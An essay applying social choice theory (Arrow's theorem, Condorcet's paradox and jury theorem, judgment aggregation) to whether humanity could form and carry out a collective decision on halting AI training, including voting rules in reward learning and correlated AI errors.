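Dietrich and List, in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a vote, which depends on the voting rule, from the incentive to do so, which also depends on what voters want. Reason-oriented voters care most about getting the group to share their judgments on the premises, so they have no incentive to lie about them. Outcome-oriented voters care most about the conclusion, so they do best by accepting every premise if they want the group to accept the conclusion and rejecting every premise if they don't. When everyone votes this way,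 premise-based voting gives the same result as a direct vote on the conclusion.

For the three blocs, that would mean no halt. It would also produce a false record, because two-thirds of people would have voted that the model was safe when two-thirds thought it was dangerous. Governments with large AI industries would have strong reasons to vote this way. A direct vote on the halt avoids the problem, since nobody gains by misreporting their answer to a single yes-or-no question. List speculates that public deliberation could encourage people to care more about reasons.

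Another family of rules is designed to find a compromise. One such rule counts how many individual answers each consistent set of answers contradicts, then chooses the set with the lowest total. With three equal blocs, the blocs' own positions tie. If bloc A had 40% of people and the others 30% each, the rule would choose bloc A's position and adopt a halt that 60% opposed. These rules treat all questions alike, but they violate independence and so give people opportunities to gain by misreporting their views.

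### Whether a group can have a view without a perfect rule

Humanity could still have a consistent view about a halt. The theorem shows that no rule of a certain kind works for every possible combination of opinions, but humanity would only need one that worked for the opinions people actually had. For example, if 80% of people thought the model was dangerous and 80% thought a halt was enforceable, at least 60% would think both. Majority voting would then support both premises and the halt.

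Real groups can also revise their judgments when they notice a conflict, as Pettit suggests. For example, the political party can drop its tax cut in September. List and Pettit themselves conclude that groups can be relatively rational and still relatively responsive to their members.

If a group revises its judgments without its members changing their minds, it has to overrule the majority on at least one question, which means giving up systematicity. With the three blocs, every consistent position contradicts two-thirds of people about the danger, the chances of enforcement or the halt itself. A company's staff may accept such a decision from their board, but a new world body would have to persuade billions of people to accept that it had overruled them on a question they had just answered. So the theorem does not rule out a consistent view for humanity, but it shows why collecting everyone's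 opinions would not be enough to produce one.

One might also question whether a group needs to be consistent at all. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) object that Pettit and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin "want to personify political communities" by holding the group, rather than its members, accountable for reasoned choice. The objection is strong for a single decision, since people can accept the result of a referendum without pretending that the world reasoned its way to it. It is weaker for a halt that lasts for years, because inspectors and companies would need rules that did not contradict one another, and anyone who wanted to challenge the halt would need to know its purpose.

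List and Pettit deliberately limited their theorem to yes-or-no judgments, leaving out degrees of confidence. If each bloc is certain of its answers, averaging them gives a probability of two-thirds that the model is dangerous, two-thirds that a halt is enforceable, and one-third that both are true. These figures are consistent, and the contradiction returns only if the group turns each one into a yes or a no depending on whether it is above one-half. A world body could therefore keep the probabilities and base its decision on the one-third chance that a halt is both needed and workable. People who accepted that figure could still disagree about whether it was high enough to justify a halt, because they might weigh the lost benefits and the risk of harm differently.

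## Checking whether individual preferences can form one collective will

People who agree about the risks of AI may still want different policies. Majority voting works well when there are only two options, such as a halt or no halt. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for two options that works for every combination of votes, gives all voters equal weight, favours neither option and lets one extra vote break a tie. But majority voting can fail once there is a third option, as List and Pettit explain in an article comparing their theorem with older results about preferences.

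### A circle of majorities

Suppose the world's people choose among three policies. They can halt the training of more capable AI models, license it so that only companies with a government permit may proceed, or race without limits. Suppose also that people divide into three blocs, whose sizes are invented for this example.

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
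| 35% | Halt | License | Race |
| 33% | License | Race | Halt |
| 32% | Race | Halt | License |

Each ranking makes sense. The third bloc, for example, dislikes all limits but would rather have a halt that binds every company than a system of permits that only the largest could get.

In head-to-head votes, halting beats licensing by 67% to 33%, because the first and third blocs prefer it. Licensing beats racing by 68% to 32%, and racing beats halting by 65% to 35%. Whichever policy the world adopts, about two-thirds of people would prefer the same alternative. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about elections in 1785. None of the three policies is a Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other option head to head.

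If the world votes on two policies first and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or license | Halt | Halt or race | Race |
| License or race | License | License or halt | Halt |
| Race or halt | Race | Race or license | License |

The policy left until last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the policy. Voters can respond by voting insincerely. Under the first order, the largest bloc ends up with racing, its last choice. If it voted for licensing in the first round, licensing would win that round and then beat racing, giving the bloc its second choice.

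### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow investigated whether some other rule could avoid such circles. He found that no rule can do so while also meeting a few modest conditions, a result that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* calls startling.

The theorem concerns rules that combine two or more people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. That ranking must compare every pair of options, and it must be transitive: if halting ranks above licensing and licensing ranks above racing, halting must rank above racing. Arrow's conditions are as follows.

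- Universal domain, as for judgments: any combination of individual rankings is allowed.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences always become the collective ones.

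Majority voting on each pair meets all four conditions, but its results are not always transitive. Other rules give a transitive ranking but violate one of the conditions, usually independence. Under the Borda count, each voter gives two points to their first choice of three, one to their second and none to their last. For every 100 people in the three blocs, halting gets 102 points, licensing 101 and racing 97. Suppose six of the 33 people in the second bloc come to prefer racing to licensing, while still ranking halting last. Racing rises to 103 points and overtakes halting, although nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

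#### Why the conditions lead to a dictator

One standard proof uses the idea of a decisive coalition. A coalition is decisive for one option over another if the collective ranking places the first above the second whenever all its members do, whatever everyone else prefers. The proof shows that any rule that meets universal domain, Pareto and independence and always gives a transitive ranking must have a dictator.

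The first step is to show that power over one pair of options spreads to every pair. Suppose a coalition that prefers halting to licensing gets its way when everyone else prefers the reverse. Now suppose its members rank halting first, licensing second and racing third, while everyone outside the coalition puts licensing first. Collectively, halting ranks above licensing because the coalition gets its way, and licensing ranks above racing because everyone agrees. Halting must therefore rank above racing. This holds however the outsiders rank halting against racing, and independence means that only preferences between those two options affect their collective order. So the coalition is also decisive for halting over racing. Repeating the argument with the options in different roles makes it decisive for every pair.

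The second step shrinks the coalition. By the Pareto principle, everyone together is decisive. Any decisive coalition of two or more people can be split into two groups. Suppose the first group has the ranking of the 35% bloc, the second group has that of the 33% bloc, and any outsiders have that of the 32% bloc. Both groups prefer licensing to racing, so the collective ranking places licensing above racing. There are then two possibilities.

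1. Halting is collectively above racing. Only the first group wanted this, so it got its way against everyone else and, by the first step, is decisive for every pair.
2. Halting is not above racing. Licensing, which is above racing, must then also be above halting. Only the second group wanted this, so it is decisive for every pair.

Either way, a smaller coalition is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive person, the dictator. It takes at most 33 halvings to get from 8.3 billion people to one.

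#### How it compares with the theorem on judgments

A preference can be written as a judgment, such as "halting is better than licensing". Condorcet's paradox then becomes a discursive dilemma in which transitivity connects the propositions. But List and Pettit show that their impossibility theorem and Arrow's don't follow from each other in a straightforward way. When they adapt their theorem to rankings, it relies on stricter conditions than Arrow's, including equal weight for every person and the same treatment of every pair of options. It does not rely on the Pareto principle, so letting a rule ignore unanimous preferences would not remove the problem.

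A group can also face one problem without the other. The three equal blocs that disagreed about danger and enforceability gave contradictory majority answers, but they could still have a clear winner if they ranked whole sets of answers. Bloc C's set says that the model is safe and a halt is enforceable. If blocs A and B both ranked it second, after their own, it would beat every other set head to head.

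### Insincere votes, agendas and rights

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a result about voting rules that pick one winner without using chance and under which at least three options can win. Any such rule either is a dictatorship or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their preferences. In the Borda example, the six people who moved racing above licensing might have been pretending, so that racing, their second choice, would win instead of halting, their last. A worldwide vote is therefore imperfect evidence of what people want. One voter among billions has little reason to vote tactically, but parties and governments could organise tactical voting.

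Agenda power is much greater when policies can vary in more than one way. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that majority preferences then usually form circles running through the whole range of possible policies. A chair who chose the right sequence of proposals could in principle lead voters from any policy to any other. Suppose, for example, that three equal blocs are dividing $100 billion in tax revenue from AI companies and each cares only about its own share.

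| Proposal | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First | 50 | 50 | 0 | A and B |
| Second | 51 | 0 | 49 | A and C |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 99 | B and C |

In three majority votes, the world goes from nearly equal shares to bloc C having almost everything. This works only if voters don't look ahead and the chair can stop the voting at the right moment. Bloc A would have no reason to support the second proposal if it foresaw the third. McKelvey's result also shows that a body that obeyed every majority vote could still be under the control of whoever wrote its agenda.

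In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen found a conflict between collective choice and individual rights. For example, two countries might be able to use an AI judge for minor court cases, but the system can serve only one of them. The cautious country would prefer that neither used it, but if one must, it would rather use the system itself, because it trusts itself more. The keen country most wants the cautious one to use it, would next like to use it itself, and least wants it to go unused. If each country has the final say over its own courts, the keen country using the system ranks above nobody using it, which ranks above the cautious country using it. Yet both countries would rather the cautious one used it than the keen one, so the collective ranking is circular.

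Sen proved that no rule can always give each of at least two parties the final say over something, respect unanimous preferences and avoid such circles. The countries might avoid this problem by making a deal, if they could trust each other to keep it. Otherwise, humanity might have to override either national rights or a preference that everyone shares.

### Riker and Mackie on the popular will

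In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker concluded from such theorems that there is often no popular will for a government to carry out. He argued that populism, by which he meant the view that policy should be whatever the people want, fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*). Riker thought democracy could offer only a chance to remove officials, which he called "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". If he was right, when a leader claims to be carrying out humanity's will on AI, that will may not exist.

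Riker supported the theorems with cases from American history. In 1846, President Polk asked Congress for money to begin acquiring the northern half of Mexico, and northern Democrats proposed banning slavery there. Riker argued that the House of Representatives' preferences formed a cycle, in which doing nothing, granting the money, and granting it with the ban would each have lost a majority vote to one of the other two.

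In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) re-examined every serious claim of this kind. He argues that Riker misread the record of the vote in 1846, and that circles, agenda control and strategic voting are not harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to undermine democracy. He was partly motivated by an acquaintance who had told him that China needed a paternalistic dictatorship because Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be meaningless.

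More recent data support Mackie on ordinary elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, report a Condorcet winner (an option that beats every other one-on-one) in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones, but in only 73.6% of 22,309 internet polls. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) used a wider mix of data, including sports results, and found a Condorcet winner in 86% of cases and an option that at least tied with every rival in another 8%. For rankings of cities, the figures were 37% and 28%, so about a third had no winner of either kind.

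Ingham thinks Mackie overstates his case. Mackie cites laboratory experiments in which committees reached stable decisions, but researchers had designed those experiments so that no Condorcet winner existed. The committees stopped voting even though a majority still preferred another option. Election data cover short lists of candidates, whereas a legislature setting taxes or dividing a budget has practically unlimited options. Under plausible assumptions about preferences, a Condorcet winner almost never exists in those settings.

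Both arguments apply to AI, but at different stages. A worldwide vote on halting, licensing or racing would resemble an election with three candidates, and the record suggests a circle would be unlikely. Negotiators writing the treaty would then have to settle how much computing power to allow, for how long, with what exemptions and with what compensation for countries that lose money. Whatever package they chose, a majority would probably prefer some change to it. Mackie's evidence therefore makes it reasonable to speak of a majority's will on the broad policy, but not on its details.

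Riker also argued that fair rules can produce different winners even when preferences don't form a circle. Suppose 51% of people rank halting first, licensing second and racing last, 35% rank them in the opposite order, and 14% prefer licensing, then racing, then halting. Halting beats each alternative with 51% of the vote. But the Borda count gives licensing 114 points and halting 102, because almost half the population ranks halting last. Mackie answers that the two methods agree in most practical cases. When they don't, people need to have chosen a rule beforehand, because otherwise each side can call its preferred winner the will of humanity.

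### Whether deliberation can remove the circle

Some patterns of disagreement make circles impossible. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on one line so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the middle person's favourite then wins every head-to-head vote.

The natural order for the AI policies is halting, licensing, racing. The preferences of the 35% and 33% blocs are single-peaked on this order, but those of the 32% bloc are not, because it ranks licensing last. Morreau (2014) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no order fits all three rankings in Condorcet's paradox. Single-peaked preferences over three options never put the middle one last, and each policy here is some bloc's last choice. If the 32% bloc came to prefer licensing to halting,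 all three blocs would have single-peaked preferences on the original order. Licensing would then beat halting by 65% to 35% and racing by 68% to 32%, even though only a third of people rank it first.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether discussion moves people's preferences in this direction. It used nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Across the polls, participants ranked the options on 13 issues, including electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy, before and after deliberating. The researchers then measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line.

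That share rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points. It rose from 51.5% to 80.3% on the issue of sharing property-tax revenue around New Haven, Connecticut. The average rise was 13.4 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, but the share fell by 0.6 points on the three most prominent issues. It rose by 14.7 points among participants who knew more at the end, compared with 5.2 among the others. According to List and colleagues, participants came closer to agreeing about what they disagreed about. They did not generally come to agree on the best option.

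These results give only limited support to the idea that deliberation could produce one will on AI. Every issue already had a Condorcet winner before the discussions, so there was no circle for deliberation to remove. Ingham makes the same objection to a related experiment. He also points out that agreeing on what the dimensions of disagreement are is not enough when there are two or more, because circles are typical in that case. *Deliberation Challenges Received Wisdom*, a summary of a 2021 article by Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy, adds that rational deliberation does not always improve group preferences. A proposed worldwide halt would also be very prominent by the time anyone voted on it, and List and colleagues found no average gain from deliberation on very prominent issues.

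Deliberation can also change which option wins, as it did on eight of the 13 issues. Before an Australian poll on replacing the Queen as head of state, participants' Condorcet winner was a directly elected president. Afterwards it was a president appointed by parliament, while people who had not taken part still favoured direct election. A world assembly on AI could likewise reach a clear view that most people in the world did not share.

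### Fair decisions without a perfect ranking

Like the theorem on judgments, Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meeting its conditions always gives a rational result, but such a rule can still give one in particular cases. The theorem also doesn't imply that all decisions are equally good. For example, nobody could reasonably call a policy humanity's will if everyone preferred a different one.

The theorem also leaves many fair procedures available. *The Condorcet set* quotes the economist Hervé Moulin, who suggests that a voting rule can pick "a reasonable substitute" when there is no Condorcet winner. For the original three blocs, several familiar rules select halting. It has the most first choices and the most Borda points. It wins an instant runoff, which eliminates racing and passes its votes to halting, and it also wins if the smallest of the three majorities is disregarded. But 65%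 of people would still rather race than halt, so the result would be a fair decision but not the one thing humanity wanted.

Arrow's framework also uses only rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel. If the 32% bloc barely preferred one option to another and the others cared intensely, a rule that counted strength of feeling could give the others more weight. But the rule would need a way to compare different people's feelings, and people would have reason to exaggerate theirs.

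Popular control may not require a single popular will. *Social Choice and Popular Control* (Ingham, 2016) offers a theory in which majorities can have control even when no option beats all the others. In Ingham's *Rule by Multiple Majorities*, several overlapping majorities have control at the same time. For instance, if any two of the three blocs could block a policy by voting together, three different majorities would each hold that power. The right to remove officials would not be enough for control, because if every candidate favoured racing, voters could replace their leaders at each election and never get a halt or a licensing system.

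### Voting rules inside AI training

AI developers already combine people's preferences when they train language models. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators repeatedly choose the better of two answers. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a "hidden ballot in the loss function". The loss function is the formula that training minimises.

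Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard reward learning ranks answers exactly as a voting rule called the Borda count does, given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to score each answer separately. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average rate of winning comparisons matches its actual rate. Since a higher score means a higher predicted rate, the answers that win most often get the highest scores. The method therefore tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate.

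It also makes the result depend on which answers developers include. Suppose the three blocs compare answers recommending halting, licensing and racing. The halting answer wins an average of 51% of its comparisons, licensing 50.5% and racing 48.5%. Then developers add a reworded copy of the racing answer, and people split evenly between the two versions. Licensing rises to about 56%, because it beats both versions, and halting falls to about 46%. Licensing now ranks first, although nobody has changed their opinion. Halpern and colleagues report one remedy, which gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but developers must then decide what counts as close.

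Real reward models have a further problem because they must score all answers with one shared set of parameters. Researchers have proved that such a model can score one answer above another even if every evaluator prefers the second. This violates the Pareto principle, which the Borda count satisfies. A company that trains on feedback from around the world could therefore produce a model that contradicts a unanimous preference.

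When preferences are circular, an alternative is a maximal lottery, which picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average. For the original blocs, it gives halting a 36% chance, licensing 30% and racing 34%. A method called Nash learning from human feedback trains language models towards such lotteries. A chatbot could give different users different answers in proportion to the lottery's probabilities, but if humanity used a lottery to decide whether to halt AI training, it would have to draw once and accept the result.

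## Judging whether humanity would decide well

A fair procedure can still pick the wrong policy. Chin and colleagues define control so that a group has it only if it reliably achieves its goals. A group that misjudges its situation cannot do that, however consistent its views are. The world's people could adopt a halt by a clear majority, wrongly believing it was enforceable, while secret training continued. They could also allow the next model because they wrongly believed it was safe, and cause a disaster that all of them wanted to avoid.

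### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's 1785 work on elections also gives a reason to trust large groups. His jury theorem concerns groups that choose by majority vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct, and it makes two assumptions about the voters.

- Competence: every voter has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one-half.
- Independence: learning that one voter is right or wrong tells you nothing about whether the others are.

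If both hold, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 100%.

Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of correctly judging whether the next AI model is dangerous. Among three voters, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same method gives the figures for larger groups.

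| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | About 75% | About 25% |
| 101 | About 98% | About 2% |

If members vote independently between two options and each is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is often wrong, but the majority in a group of 101 seldom is. By the same mathematics, the majority in a large group is almost always wrong if each member is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right.

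The theorem extends to more than two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), List and Goodin showed that a very large group of independent voters will almost certainly pick the correct option if each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. In a choice between halting, licensing and racing, a 36% chance of each voter picking the correct policy would be enough if they had a 32% chance of picking each wrong one.

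These results seem too good to be true. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that 100,000 voters who were each right just 51% of the time would produce a wrong majority only about once in eight billion votes. Real democracies make mistakes far more often, so at least one of the assumptions must usually be false, and Dietrich and Spiekermann say it is independence.

### Shared causes of error

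People can make the same mistake without influencing one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and stops them from talking to each other. The advisers all use the same theories to interpret figures that make the banks look healthier than they are. If one adviser misses the recession, the others probably will too, and asking a thousand more would hardly help. People voting on a halt would also share much of their evidence, some of it from tests that AI companies run on their own models.

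Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that competence and independence are hard to defend together. If we consider one particular question and hold fixed all the shared evidence and other common influences, voters who don't copy one another can be independent, because only private factors still vary, such as how well each voter slept. But nobody can tell whether the voters are competent on that question without knowing whether the evidence is misleading, and knowing that requires already knowing the answer.

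Across a large class of questions, such as all criminal trials, competence is plausible because misleading evidence is the exception. Someone who noticed that they were usually wrong could also improve by reversing their judgments. But independence fails, because if 99 out of 100 voters got a question wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the remaining voter probably got it wrong too.

A halt is closer to the first situation. It would be a single decision about an unfamiliar technology, and there is no record of similar decisions to show how often people get them right. Even a good record could mislead. Suppose one new model in 20 is dangerous and everybody calls every model safe. Each voter is right 95% of the time, and so is the majority, but they miss every dangerous model.

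### A ceiling below certainty

Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a jury theorem with more realistic assumptions. Voters need to be independent only once the question and all the common causes are fixed. Their accuracy may vary from question to question, but it must be high at least as often as it is low. For example, it must be 70% at least as often as it is 30%.

Under these assumptions, larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling. The ceiling is the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which the chances are even. If the economic advisers are likely to be right on 80% of questions and likely to be wrong on the other 20%, adding more advisers cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%.

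A simple case shows how a shared source creates such a ceiling. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone follows the same source, which is right 60% of the time. Otherwise each person judges independently and is also right 60% of the time. A huge electorate is almost always right when people judge independently, but only 60% of the time when they follow the source. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. A group of 101 already reaches 79%, so adding the rest of the world's 8.3 billion people raises accuracy by only about one percentage point.

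A large group can even do worse than one person if voters' accuracy is low more often than the new theorem allows. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, half of all questions are easy and half are difficult, and each voter is right 99% of the time on the easy ones and 49% of the time on the difficult ones. A single voter is right on 74% of questions, but a huge electorate is right on only 50%, because it gets every easy question right and every difficult one wrong.

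Once a group is near its ceiling, better evidence and better judgment help more than extra voters. Deliberation exposes people to more of the same influences, but Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that it can still improve a group's decisions by making difficult questions easier. Deliberation can also spread misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that members of very large bodies may feel less responsible and make less effort. In a decision about a halt, new tests of a model by several separate teams would probably help more than another billion votes from people who had read the same company report.

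A few experts could decide more accurately than many ordinary voters if the voters often share a source. A majority of five experts who are each right 80% of the time is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent. A majority of 101 ordinary voters is right 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 79% if they share a source half the time, as above. However, experts may also share misleading evidence, as the economic advisers did. The philosopher David Estlund also objects to rule by experts because nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who is competent, and the people left out could reasonably refuse to accept the experts' authority.

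### When people consult the same AI models

Much of the world could come to rely on the same AI models. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that relying on a shared source can make a group worse off even if the source is more accurate than any member. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. If both use it, the second firm to hire gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own ranking might have led it to someone better.

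Something similar can happen in a vote. If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. An AI model with 62% accuracy would be more accurate than any one of them, but if all three followed it, the majority would be right only 62% of the time. With 101 such voters, the model would need about 98% accuracy to avoid making the majority less accurate.

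*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives less reason to worry about monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. It finds a limit to the losses in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. This is only partly reassuring about a vote on a halt, because the world would be making a single decision, while a market makes many hires and some will turn out well.

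AI models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much it helps to consult several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong, and that more accurate models agreed more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each only 70% accurate would score about 95%.

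*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The measure exaggerates how alike the models' reasoning is, since two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors. But all three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

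An AI model could decide the result of a vote by persuading only a minority of people. Suppose everyone first reaches an independent judgment with 60% accuracy, and then one-sixth of people (about 1.4 billion worldwide) switch to whatever the model recommends. If the model is wrong, the share of people who vote correctly falls to five-sixths of 60%, or half. With any more followers, a huge electorate would be wrong whenever the model was. If people's own judgments were 80% accurate, more than three-eighths of people would have to follow the model for this to happen.

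Spiro also tested whether Metaculus forecasters had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasters moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the truth explained the shift. This is weak evidence that people resist AI influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Metaculus attracts unusually skilled forecasters. For its post-launch comparison, the study also used the first reading of each forecast after February 1, 2023, when few forecasters can have been using AI for long.

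### When AI advice would help

Whether shared AI advice improves a group's decisions depends on how independent its members were before. In the earlier case, where people followed one source half the time, a huge electorate was right 80% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time would improve on that even if everyone followed it blindly. People's errors may already have been alike before they could consult AI models. Spiro found that forecasters' biases before ChatGPT varied across topics in much the same way as the models' biases, with a correlation of 0.87. But the comparison covered only five topics, so chance could explain the correlation.

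AI models are also becoming more accurate. The models Spiro tested forecast much worse than the Metaculus community. In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters still led a team of the best AI systems by 20 points per question in Metaculus's own comparison. By summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The best model's 90.5% on Colombian law suggests that many people would answer legal questions better with its help.

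These scores measure only the models, and voters benefit from a model only if they ask it useful questions and can tell good advice from bad. On Metaculus, they can learn which models to trust because events eventually settle each question. Nobody could check this way whether a model was right about the danger of its successor before deciding whether to allow that successor. The model's maker might also lose money from a halt, which would give everyone who relied on the model a common source of bias.

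### Whether to vote on the reasons or the result

The voting procedure also affects accuracy. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz 2006) uses Condorcet's theorem to compare premise-based voting, which settles each condition separately, with a direct vote on the conclusion. Their *Democracy and Argument* uses the example of a university department deciding whether a colleague deserves tenure for both teaching and research.

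Their method also works for a halt that is justified only if the next model is dangerous and the halt can be enforced. Suppose each condition is true half the time, the two are unrelated, and each voter judges each condition independently with 60% accuracy.

| | Premise-based vote | Direct vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 voters reach the right decision | 71% | 73% |
| 3 voters reach it for the right reasons | 42% | 30% |
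| 101 voters reach the right decision | 98% | 75% |
| 101 voters reach it for the right reasons | 96% | Less than 1% |

When both conditions hold, each voter recognises both only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so a large group voting directly almost never halts when it should. It is right 75% of the time only because a halt is unjustified in three cases out of four. With three voters, the direct vote does slightly better because voters can reach the right decision despite a false belief. For example, someone who believes that the model is safe and that a halt is unenforceable will still be right to oppose a halt if one of those beliefs is false.

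Bovens and Rabinowicz found that a group is always more likely to reach the right answer for the right reasons with premise-based voting, and usually more likely to reach the right answer at all. A direct vote can do better when voters are few and not very accurate, and both conditions are unlikely to hold. If voters are more than about 71% accurate on each condition, most of them get both right, and very large groups do well under either procedure.

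These results favour asking people worldwide about danger and enforceability separately, but only if they judge independently and don't misreport their views to get the outcome they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the better procedure depends on what voters know. If they judge the overall decision better than its parts, a direct vote may be more accurate.

### Questions without a correct answer

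Jury theorems apply only if one option is correct regardless of how the group votes. Factual questions, such as whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon, meet this condition. Some critics deny that there are correct answers to questions that depend partly on what people value, such as whether to risk a catastrophe for faster medical progress.

Bovens and Rabinowicz reply that people who lose a vote often think the majority made a mistake, even when they accept its right to decide. That would make little sense if the majority's decision were correct by definition. Dietrich notes that a choice between two actions can have a correct answer if everyone shares the same goal, because one action may achieve it and the other may not. People who all wanted to keep the risk of extinction below an agreed level could be right or wrong about whether a halt would do so. But the world's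 people have not agreed on a level, and a jury theorem can't be used to determine what it should be.

A decision could also count as correct if it benefits most people, with each voter judging only their own interests. Suppose 60% of people would benefit from a halt and each person has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether they would. About 54% would then vote for the halt, so the majority would make the correct decision.

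But this relies on both sides being about equally good at recognising their interests. Someone who lost a job because of a halt would know it, but someone it saved from a disaster might never find out. If the people who stood to gain recognised this only 55% of the time, and those who stood to lose did so 95% of the time, the halt would get 35% of the vote.

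## Judging whether societies can steer AI

Even if humanity decided to halt AI training and was right to do so, somebody would still have to notice secret training runs, decide how to respond and act. They would have to do this again when developers found a way around the response.

Engineers call such a cycle a control loop. Chin and colleagues describe it as sensing, decision-making and intervention, with each new round of sensing also measuring what the last intervention did. A thermostat senses a room's temperature, determines whether the room is too cold and, if so, turns on the heating. If it took a reading only once a year, it would still perform all three functions, but too rarely to keep the room warm.

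### How many responses a regulator needs

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he used a game to show what limits a regulator. One player picks a disturbance, the other sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
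|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | b | a | c |
| Disturbance 2 | a | c | b |
| Disturbance 3 | c | b | a |

The second player can always get outcome a by answering the three disturbances with responses 2, 1 and 3 respectively. They could also force b or c. A player who had only response 1 would get whatever outcome the opponent chose.

Ashby assumed that the same response to two different disturbances never produces the same outcome. Suppose there are 100 kinds of disturbance and 10 kinds of response. Each response can produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so the ten responses together can produce it for at most ten. The 100 disturbances must therefore lead to at least ten different outcomes, however well the regulator chooses its responses. Ensuring a single outcome would take at least 100 kinds of response. Ashby's law of requisite variety is that a regulator needs a range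 of responses to match the range of disturbances it faces.

If developers had 100 ways of evading a halt and inspectors had ten responses, from a warning letter to seizing computer chips, the inspectors could not guarantee full compliance. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, at least ten different outcomes would remain possible. But the law only counts outcomes, and several of these might be harmless.

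The assumption about columns is also strong, since cutting the power to a data centre stops many kinds of secret training in the same way. Ashby allowed for this too. If each outcome can appear up to five times in a column, the minimum falls from ten outcomes to two, and if it can appear ten times, to one. A few blunt responses can therefore replace many precise ones, though they may also stop a lot of harmless computing.

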